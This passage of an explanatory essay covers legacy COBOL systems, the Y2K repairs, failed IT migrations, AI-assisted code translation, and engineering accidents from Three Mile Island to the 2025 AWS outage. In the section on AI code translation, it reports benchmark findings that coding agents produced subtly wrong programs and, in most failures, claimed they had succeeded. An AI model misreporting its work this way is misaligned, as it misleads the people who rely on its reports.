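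Estimates of the time lost to technical debt often come from asking developers. For *Code Red* (2022), Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg used companies' own records instead. They used software to rate the quality of 30,737 files from 39 commercial programs, then compared the ratings with records of faults and of how long programmers took to resolve each issue. Issues in low-quality code took on average 124% longer to resolve than those in high-quality code, and the worst delays were about nine times as long. Low-quality files also had 15 times as many faults.

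Tornhill founded the company that sells the rating software, so he had an interest in the result. Difficult tasks may also explain some of the difference, because they produce messy code and would take longer even if the code were well written. But they are unlikely to explain such a large difference alone. The difference also fits Naur's account, since a programmer who does not understand a piece of code has to work out what it does before changing it.

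## COBOL and mainframe systems in government and banking (1959–2026)

In 1959 a committee of computer manufacturers, large users and US government agencies began designing a programming language for business. Until then, a customer who switched to another make of computer usually had to rewrite its programs. The committee's language, COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), worked on different makes, and in December 1960 the same program ran on two rival manufacturers' machines. The US Defense Department wanted COBOL on the computers it bought, so manufacturers supplied it. COBOL instructions, such as `SUBTRACT FEE FROM BALANCE`, look a little like English, partly so that managers could read them.

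Large COBOL programs mostly run on mainframes, big computers that process huge numbers of transactions and have spare components that take over when others fail. Banks value mainframes for this reliability, according to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*. IBM has kept its newer mainframes compatible with the System/360, so old programs still run on them. COBOL also suits accounting because it stores money as exact decimal digits. Many other languages normally store fractions in binary, which cannot represent ten cents exactly.

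The programs also last because people have built so much around them. *COBOL still runs critical business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) points to decades of business rules and links to other systems. Many of those rules exist only in the code. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) gives the example of programs that work out how much an insurer owes on a claim.

### A rule without a reason

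Suppose a health insurer requires patients to pay the first $250 of a bill (the deductible) and then covers 80% of the rest. A patient has a bill of $1,000, and a second insurer has already paid $600 of it. A made-up COBOL program might calculate the payment like this:

```
IF PLAN-CODE = "K7"
    COMPUTE PAYMENT = (BILL - OTHER-PAID - DEDUCTIBLE) * 0.80
ELSE
    COMPUTE PAYMENT = (BILL - DEDUCTIBLE) * 0.80 - OTHER-PAID
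END-IF
```

A patient on plan K7 gets (1,000 − 600 − 250) × 0.80 = $120, while anyone else gets (1,000 − 250) × 0.80 − 600 = $0.

Suppose the company's handbook doesn't mention K7. The exception may exist because a large employer negotiated better terms in 1986, because a court ordered them, or because a programmer made a mistake that nobody noticed, since customers rarely report overpayments. Deleting the exception could break a contract, and keeping it could waste money for decades. The code shows exactly what the insurer pays, but not whether it should pay that amount. In Naur's terms, the missing reason was part of the program's theory.

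### The year 2000 problem

In the late 1990s organisations around the world had to search their old code for dates that stored the year as two digits. Programmers had often done this because early memory was expensive and a punched card held only 80 characters. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, admitted in 1998 that he had done it as a young programmer and had been proud of the space he saved.

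A program that calculates ages by subtracting two-digit years works through 1999. In 2000, it calculates the age of a person born in 1935 as 00 − 35 = −35. If it stores ages in a COBOL field that can't hold a minus sign, it records 35, and the 65-year-old appears too young for a pension.

Programmers could expand every year to four digits, but they then had to change every file and program that shared the date. Or they could use a "window", for example treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. This was cheaper, but only postponed the problem. In 2019 the software company Splunk warned customers that its product would misread two-digit years from January 2020.

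Finding the dates was much of the work of fixing the year 2000 problem. A programmer might have named a date field "X1", or hidden the year inside an account number. Organisations had to list their programs and work out which depended on each other, and some discovered they no longer had the source code. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001. Forecasts of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

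Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain, yet had no obvious disaster. He thought many organisations could have waited to see what broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that started late could use other people's fixes, and that some depended less on old software. Programmers had also found real faults in tests, though they missed a few. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in 2000 and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

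Quiggin is probably right that much of the checking was excessive, since a small shop could correct a wrong date on a receipt. But a bank could not safely wait for its accounts to fail. Waiting would only have worked for faults that were easy to see, and the laboratory's error went unnoticed for months. Many organisations also didn't know which programs were harmless until they had paid somebody to look.

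### The US government's oldest systems

The repairs kept old programs running but did not replace them. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 federal agencies to name the three old systems that most needed modernising, and the agencies named 69. GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, operating cost and the risk of cyberattack. Its report *Information Technology* (2025) covers the 11 systems with the worst scores, which were 23 to 60 years old, with a median age of 41.

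Eight of the 11 systems used outdated languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. Both of the Treasury's systems ran on COBOL and assembly language. Assembly is harder to read than COBOL because each instruction corresponds closely to a single processor operation. Kevin Walsh of GAO said in the agency's podcast interview *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that many of the staff who knew how to maintain such systems had retired or left.

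GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them. Four of the other seven were also on the new list of 11. Only three of those 11 had a complete plan, with milestones, a description of the work and arrangements for the old system. The Defense Department was already modernising its 60-year-old system without a documented plan. Walsh blamed shortages of money and expertise, along with the size and importance of the systems.

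GAO suggested that Congress require agencies to make such plans. On 21 April 2026 Maxwell Frost and two other members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, which went to the House oversight committee. According to MeriTalk's *House Bill Takes Aim at Cutting Federal Agency Legacy IT Tech* (2026), the bill would give agencies' chief information officers duties but no new money. LegiPlex's bill tracker, *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026* (2026), lists no step after the bill's introduction and no matching bill in the Senate. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

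### Unemployment benefits in 2020

Old systems can seem to work well until somebody needs to change them. When the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States, unemployment claims rose far above the previous record, and Congress extended benefits to gig workers and others who had never qualified before. New Jersey's governor appealed for people who knew COBOL. Congress also wanted to replace a larger share of people's lost wages, but many states' systems could not make that calculation. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What did and didn't work in unemployment insurance during the pandemic*, a flat payment was the only feasible option, so every recipient got an extra $600 a week. Most of them then received more than they had earned at work.

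In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, the economist Michael Navarrete (2026) tried to estimate how the old systems affected consumer spending. He compared 28 states that used COBOL for unemployment benefits with 22 that had replaced it, using data that covered about 10% of US credit and debit card spending. He measured how much spending changed in each group after the national emergency declaration of 13 March 2020, then took the difference between the two changes. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that their spending would otherwise have moved in parallel.

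Spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states over the rest of the year. But those states were more Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more. The difference shrank to 2.8 points when Navarrete adjusted for each state's 2016 Republican vote share, and to 2.6 points when he also adjusted for infections, deaths and five other characteristics, such as poverty and education. He estimated that the old systems had cost the economy at least $40 billion.

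The richest quarter of consumers, who were the least likely to lose their jobs, showed no significant difference, which fits Navarrete's explanation. The delays he could measure fit it less well. In the COBOL states, the share of claims that took more than 70 days rose only 2.1 percentage points more than elsewhere. Across all states, that share averaged about 19% from June to December 2020, up from less than 2.5% before the pandemic. It is hard to see how so few extra delays could cut everyone's spending by 2.8%. Navarrete replies that the official figures leave out the time spent trying to file a claim, that some people gave up, and that each household's lost spending reduces other people's income. These explanations are plausible, but he cannot tell from his data how much each mattered. Attitudes to the virus may also explain more of the difference than a single vote share can capture.

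He also accepts that COBOL may only be a sign that a system is old in other ways. Before the pandemic, states that used COBOL had a smaller share of very late payments than the others. Programmers had been extending Wisconsin's system for 50 years, and it had about 8.6 million lines of code. The state had to expand the team that handled rejected claims from 16 people to 140. Florida had replaced its system with one in a newer language in 2013, but the new system became notorious for crashing in 2020.

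Navarrete estimates that all 28 states could modernise for less than $500 million. He bases this on a single Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million and assumes it stays within budget. GAO's list of unfinished projects suggests the estimate is optimistic.

### TSB's move to a new platform

After the British bank TSB split from Lloyds, it continued to rent Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish group Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, and Sabadell's technology company, Sabis, built a new platform for the bank. TSB moved its customers' accounts to the new platform over a weekend in April 2018.

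Some customers then saw money disappear from their accounts, and others could see strangers' accounts, according to Computer Weekly. Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some of them for weeks, while fraudsters exploited the confusion. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, put the total cost to the bank at £330 million. Regulators fined TSB a further £48.65 million in 2022.

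TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes the firm's report, which concluded that TSB had gone live with a system that was "neither stable nor complete", and that Sabis was not ready to run it. FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review* reports that Sabis had recommended testing only one of the data centres, to avoid interrupting cash machines. TSB also had no separate environment for load testing. Tech Monitor quotes the investigators' finding that staff ran these tests on equipment already serving customers, which limited what they could try.

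The regulators found that the data had moved successfully. TSB's trouble therefore came from the new platform rather than a forgotten rule in the old one. Even an organisation that copies every account correctly can fail if it doesn't know how the new system will behave when millions of people log in. A bank that has seen this happen to a competitor has a good reason to delay replacing its mainframe.

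### How much COBOL is there?

Articles about COBOL often include very large numbers. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) puts the amount in use at "hundreds of billions of lines" and estimates that COBOL handles 95% of US cash machine transactions. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, which introduced a test for AI models, gives the same 95% figure and puts the amount of code at 800 billion lines. Neither shows where its numbers came from.

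The research firm Gartner estimated in the 1990s that about 200 billion lines of COBOL existed. In 2017 a Reuters graphic gave 220 billion, along with the 95% figure, and many later articles copied both. The 800 billion figure comes from a survey published in 2022 by Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools. People who worked with COBOL reported how much their organisations had, and the researchers scaled up the answers to the whole world.

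The two totals differ because people arrived at them in different ways. Programmers almost certainly did not write 580 billion new lines in five years. No one can check either total because most of the code is private. A few very large answers can dominate a survey like this, and many respondents were probably guessing. The number of lines is also a poor measure of importance, since companies keep copies and programs they hardly use. 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) reports a more modest claim from OpenAI, that nearly 40% of the world's banks rely on COBOL systems, though that could mean anything from one program to all of a bank's software.

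### AI that reads and translates COBOL

Anthropic published a post on 23 February 2026 to promote Claude Code, its AI programming tool. The company wrote that AI could map how old programs depend on one another and document workflows nobody remembered, so that modernisation would take months instead of years. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their largest one-day drop since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026).

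The fall is evidence of investors' fears, but not of what the tool could do. IBM already had its own AI translator, and *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) had described how the company checked the translator's output. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* reported IBM's objection that moving code does not reproduce decades of work on fitting software to hardware. An executive at the services company Ensono told customers that AI made it easier to stay on the mainframe. The bank Morgan Stanley, however, used its own AI tool to modernise more than 17 million lines of COBOL and other old code, according to CIO Dive.

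In tests from early 2026, AI did well on small programs and badly on large ones. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which covered several languages, AI agents passed 91.3% of tests on projects with fewer than 10,000 lines, but 15.3% on those with more than 50,000. On COBOL, Tchourakov and colleagues, whose company sells a coding agent, found that the best model completed 34.8% of tasks. Its errors were hard to notice. One agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, yet its program ran normally and passed 24 of 29 tests. In 97% of failures, the agent reported that it had succeeded.

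In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code translate 12 features of a working program for managing shopping centres from Visual Basic 6, another old language, into C#. The engineer who maintained the program first listed by hand 331 rules and database operations in the old code. The agent then translated each feature in one attempt, in about five minutes on average. It preserved 92% of the behaviour of simple features but only 47% for complex ones. The second figure comes from only two features, and an engineer would normally ask the agent to correct its mistakes. The researchers could measure the losses only because the engineer still understood the original program.

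Newer models are considerably better. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reported in October that OpenAI's latest models mostly passed the company's own COBOL tests. The best model that month scored 69.83% on a general test of rewriting programs in another language (Vals AI, *Code Migration*, 2026).

Many of the remaining errors come from small differences between languages. If a calculation of interest gives $10.128, COBOL stores $10.12 unless the programmer has written the word `ROUNDED`. A translated program that rounds to the nearest cent would store $10.13. The difference averages half a cent per account, or about $5,000 for a million accounts each time the program runs. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a COBOL program that reads each number from a fixed position in a record. An AI model translated it into C code that skips spaces and reads the next number. If the first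 position is blank, the C program reads the second number as the first.

Software can now catch some of these errors with certainty. *IRONPROOF* (2026) presents a system that translates COBOL into Python and passes both versions to a solver, a program that checks logical statements. The solver either proves that the two always give the same result or produces an input for which they differ. If they differ, an AI model can try to repair the translation. The proof depends on how accurately the system represents what the COBOL does, but it covers cases that no tester would think of.

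Even with a perfect proof, the insurer would not know why plan K7 is different. A faithful translation has to keep the exception, whether it began as a contract or as a mistake. AI can also describe old code in plain English, and *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) checks such descriptions by running the original program. This is useful, and far more programmers can read Python than COBOL, so a new team might begin to rebuild a theory of the program. But running the program can only confirm that K7 customers get $120. Somebody would have to look for the contract to find out whether the insurer still owes it to them.

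## Accidents caused by interactions nobody foresaw (1979–2026)

A bank that finds a mistake in its old software can usually correct the accounts later, but the operators of a nuclear power plant may have only minutes to work out what is wrong, and the plant may never have behaved that way before. This happened to the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

### Three Mile Island

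The plant had two separate loops of water. The first carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where it boiled water in the second loop to drive a turbine. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air system that controlled some valves. Water had leaked into that system at least twice before.

The turbine shut down automatically. Water in the first loop grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve, as the designers intended. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6% of the core's former heat, so the core needed cooling. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked both of their pipes, perhaps because nobody had reopened the valves after a test two days earlier. A maintenance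 tag covered one of the valves' two warning lights. The operators opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay did little harm except to distract them.

The relief valve should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, so the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed whether the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had moved. The reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water in 100 minutes.

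No instrument showed how much water covered the core. The operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the first loop. A high level there normally meant the core had plenty of water. But as the pressure fell, water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge rose while the core was drying out. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so they shut down one of the two emergency pumps protecting the core and reduced the flow from the other.

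Another clue was the heat of the pipe below the relief valve, but a small leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, so the operators discounted it. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Someone closed a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

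Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but did not consider their error the fundamental cause. The operators had roughly followed their training and instrument readings.

### Perrow's theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such accidents are inevitable in some technologies. He counted four failures at Three Mile Island. In a later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that three of them had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

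Designers can prepare for single failures, but combinations of failures are far more numerous. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion sets of four. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all.

Perrow used two properties to identify the technologies most at risk. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts can affect one another in ways that people did not plan and cannot immediately see or understand. It is common where parts sit close together, where one part serves several purposes, or where operators have only indirect information, such as the level in a pressuriser. Perrow called the opposite "linear". On an assembly line, for example, if a machine in the middle breaks, everyone can see what will happen further along.

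A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, people cannot easily pause it or substitute something else, and a failure in one part soon affects the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can take the class or the students can wait. His chart combined complexity and coupling.

| | Linear | Complex |
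|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams | Nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loosely coupled | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow expected "system accidents" in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them normal because they come from the design, not because they are common. He thought most accidents have simpler, more preventable causes. He did not count the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters as system accidents, because managers, designers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

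He doubted that more safety devices would help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one of his examples. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also make people overconfident. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint had a backup rubber seal, but the cold affected both seals.

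Perrow also thought managers of these technologies faced contradictory demands. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion and only people at the top can see the whole plant. But operators also need authority because the plant is complex, and they are closest to the strange behaviour and best placed to understand it. He concluded that society should redesign the most dangerous technologies, scale them back or abandon them.

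### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat people with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off if the settings were wrong. The company left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years, partly from older code. The company excluded programming errors from its safety analysis, which put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode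 at 4 in a billion without justifying the figure.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron. One part of the program had already read the "x" and was taking about eight seconds to set the magnets, so it missed the change. Another part read the "e" and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The machine then fired the strong beam with no target in the way.

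The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. A second man died after the same thing happened in April.

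After the first accident, the company's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator reproduced the fault. It occurred only when the operator typed quickly, so her experience had made the accident more likely. Leveson and Turner report that Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it himself.

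The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever new students edited the settings in unusual ways, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. Years of safe use had therefore been poor evidence that the code was safe. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software. Engineers have only partly acted on this conclusion. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the remaining hardware backups.

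### Ariane 5

Unlike the Therac-25, whose software contained a plain programming error, the European rocket Ariane 5 failed even though nearly every part did what its specification required. It exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a single number.

Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One calculation, which helped to align the instruments before launch, continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had once let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but Ariane 5 did not need it. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

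The calculation produced a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and the software converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds after ignition the value was too large to convert.

The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down, on the assumption that its hardware had broken and the other unit could take over. But the standby unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit sent a diagnostic message, the main computer interpreted it as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to correct an error that did not exist. The rocket veered, began to break up and, as designed, destroyed itself.

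Engineers had identified seven values that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that these could not grow too large. Nobody had checked this against Ariane 5's planned flight path, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. The main simulations used other software in place of the two units. The board thought a ground test using the real unit and the expected flight data would have revealed the problem.

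Ariane 5's engineers had reused a software module whose interface didn't specify the speed above which it would fail. The inquiry board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until they can show that it is correct.

### The blackout of 2003

Power grids protect their equipment with relays, which disconnect a line or generator when they detect trouble. The electricity then takes other routes. Suppose four lines each carry 70 units and have a limit of 100. If one disconnects, the other three carry about 93 each. If another disconnects, the remaining two would have to carry 140 each, so their relays disconnect them as well. The whole area then loses power, even though each relay has protected its own line.

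On 14 August 2003, a similar series of failures caused a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working at 2.14 p.m. without the operators knowing. Over the next two hours, three major lines sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. At 4.06 p.m. another important line disconnected, although no tree had touched it, because its relay registered the heavy load and low voltage as a short circuit. Six minutes later, much of the region had lost power. The blackout affected about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

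The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the search for the fault in the alarm software, which had about four million lines of code. Two parts of the program had tried to change the same data at the same moment.

The task force concluded that people could have prevented the blackout. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, FirstEnergy could have stopped it by cutting power to part of the Cleveland area. NERC, the industry's reliability council, objected in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to listing even a failed alarm or a tree as a cause, because organisations had decided how to train staff and when to trim trees. The cascade fits Perrow's theory well, but the two hours before it look more like ordinary neglect.

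### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley spent time with air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of two aircraft carriers. The psychologist Karl Weick later joined them. They found that people in these "high-reliability organisations" worried constantly about small failures and distrusted simple explanations. Whoever knew most made the decision in an emergency, and on a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing.

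This was a possible answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority, since the carriers had a strict chain of command and still let junior staff act. But the researchers had chosen organisations with good records and not compared them with others that worked the same way but had accidents. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues reply that hardly any organisation in a dangerous business would fail this test, because the authorities would soon close any that did.

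The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some of which involved safety measures, although the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion had seemed to favour the optimists. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an air base in Greenland. It had been circling there so that its crew could check on the base's early-warning radar if contact was lost. If a bomb had exploded, it could have cut off contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to check it, and commanders might have thought the Soviet Union had attacked.

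Sagan also found that military organisations often failed to learn from such events because they had reputations to protect. He judged that Perrow's theory explained the record better. That judgement is reasonable, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a reader could take Sagan's long list of near misses as proof of either luck or strong defences.

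### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who had investigated the Therac-25, thought both sides had defined their terms too vaguely to settle the argument. Perrow classified whole industries, although two nuclear plants can have very different designs. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some technologies to be complex because they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues also argue that his chart is bad at predicting accidents. It puts aircraft in the most dangerous corner, though they rarely crash, and mining lower down, even though mining has always been dangerous. They add that refineries and chemical plants have many accidents although manufacturing is in the safest corner, but this example is less fair, because Perrow listed chemical plants separately among the most dangerous.

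They make a similar complaint about the optimists. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them and leave enough space for someone to correct a mistake. A sailor can safely stop a landing at sea because there is usually little other traffic, but a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway.

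Leveson's own approach treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers decide what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming too close together. They then check that some person or device can prevent it and gets accurate information. An accident can therefore happen without anything breaking. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software both worked as specified, but the lander was probably lost because the software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and turned off the engines too early.

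Three Mile Island and the 2003 blackout fit this account, because in both cases the people in control had false beliefs about the systems they were controlling. The account is also more useful to engineers than Perrow's chart, because they can use it to check a particular design. But almost any accident looks like a failure of control afterwards, so the account is hard to test as a theory. Engineers also can't write a rule against an interaction they haven't thought of, although a broad rule may cover it by chance.

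### Mistaken beliefs about metal

On 28 April 1988, a large section of roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. In 2011, the sociologist John Downer used the accident to argue that Perrow had missed a kind of failure that simplifying a system would not prevent.

After almost 90,000 flights, many of them short hops through salty air, the aircraft had tiny cracks in its skin along a whole row of rivets, and these suddenly joined up. Boeing's engineers had believed, with evidence, that cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that if the skin tore, reinforcing strips would limit the damage to a small flap, which would let the air out safely.

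Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. Engineers cannot rule such accidents out, because every test depends on assumptions about which conditions matter. He expected them to be most common in new kinds of design, where experience has had little chance to expose mistakes. Engineers can also learn more from them than from Perrow's accidents. Four particular failures may never coincide again, but other old aircraft had the same rivets, and regulators ordered airlines to inspect them. Investigators also blamed Aloha's maintenance, so the accident was at least partly avoidable.

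Ariane 5 arguably fits Downer's theory better than Perrow's. The rocket was complex, but it was destroyed because of one false belief about how large a number could get.

### Why flying became safe

Commercial aviation became much safer as aircraft became much more complicated, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the view that complexity means danger. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a factor of about 39.

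Fatal crashes are so rare that the figures vary a great deal from year to year. The airlines' association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. In June 2025 an Air India crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board, almost as many as died on all the flights IATA counted in 2024.

Perrow accepted that flying had become about as safe as anything risky can be. He credited designers with reducing complexity, since jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and with loosening the coupling by keeping aircraft further apart.

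The industry also changes its designs slowly. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and airlines still buy its descendants, so engineers have decades of experience with much of the design. But Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and many pilots did not know it existed. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

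After a crash, investigators publish their findings so that airlines and manufacturers everywhere can correct the same fault. Under international rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Pilots and controllers also report lesser mistakes. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential system for these reports since 1976, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The Therac-25's users had nothing comparable. The manufacturer told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had already heard about at least two suspected ones.

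Aviation shows that a complex, tightly coupled technology can become very safe, but not that every such technology will. Airlines make about 40 million flights a year, so rare faults appear sooner, and a crash, though terrible, destroys one aircraft. The world has only a few hundred nuclear reactors, and meltdowns do too much harm for the industry to learn by having many of them.

### Two failures in 2025

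Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the conclusions of a 49-member panel, which blamed many interacting factors rather than a single fault. The main problem was high voltage, whereas in 2003 it was low voltage and heavy loads. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

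Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. If power stations do not absorb enough of it, the voltage rises. That morning the operators noticed power swinging across the grid, and the steps they took reduced the swings but also raised the voltage. Soon after 12.30 p.m. generators began to disconnect, in some cases to protect themselves. Many had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further, and more disconnected. According to Digital Substation, the collapse took about 90 seconds, and full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

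People immediately argued about whether Spain's reliance on solar and wind power was to blame. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) quotes ENTSO-E's president, who blamed voltage control, not renewables. The two are hard to separate completely, because most of Spain's wind and solar plants did not adjust to changes in voltage as conventional power stations should. But Spain could change the rules and equipment behind this without giving up solar power.

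The other failure began late on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. It disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and many other services. Amazon traced it to the automatic system that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Virginia data centres.

One program wrote plans that listed the current addresses. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect, so the work could continue if one failed. That night one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had applied a much newer one. The slow copy then replaced that plan with its older one. The faster copy ran its routine cleanup, which deleted plans that were long out of date, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB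 with no addresses, so nothing could connect to it.

Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours. But Amazon's system for starting new servers depended on the DynamoDB database, and during the outage it had lost track of many of its machines. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so much work to do at once that tasks expired before it could finish them, and new ones joined the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and customers could not start servers normally until the following afternoon.

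Programmers call a fault like this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Race conditions also caused the Tyler overdoses and stopped FirstEnergy's alarms. They are hard to find by testing, since the program works correctly unless events happen in an unusual order. Amazon switched off both address programs worldwide until it could fix them.

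## How people overrate their own understanding (2002–2026)

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University reported that people are much worse than they think at explaining how everyday devices work, even ones as simple as a zip. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Rate, explain, rate again

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 stands for a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 for little more than a vague image. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after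 answering a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and another after reading an expert's explanation.

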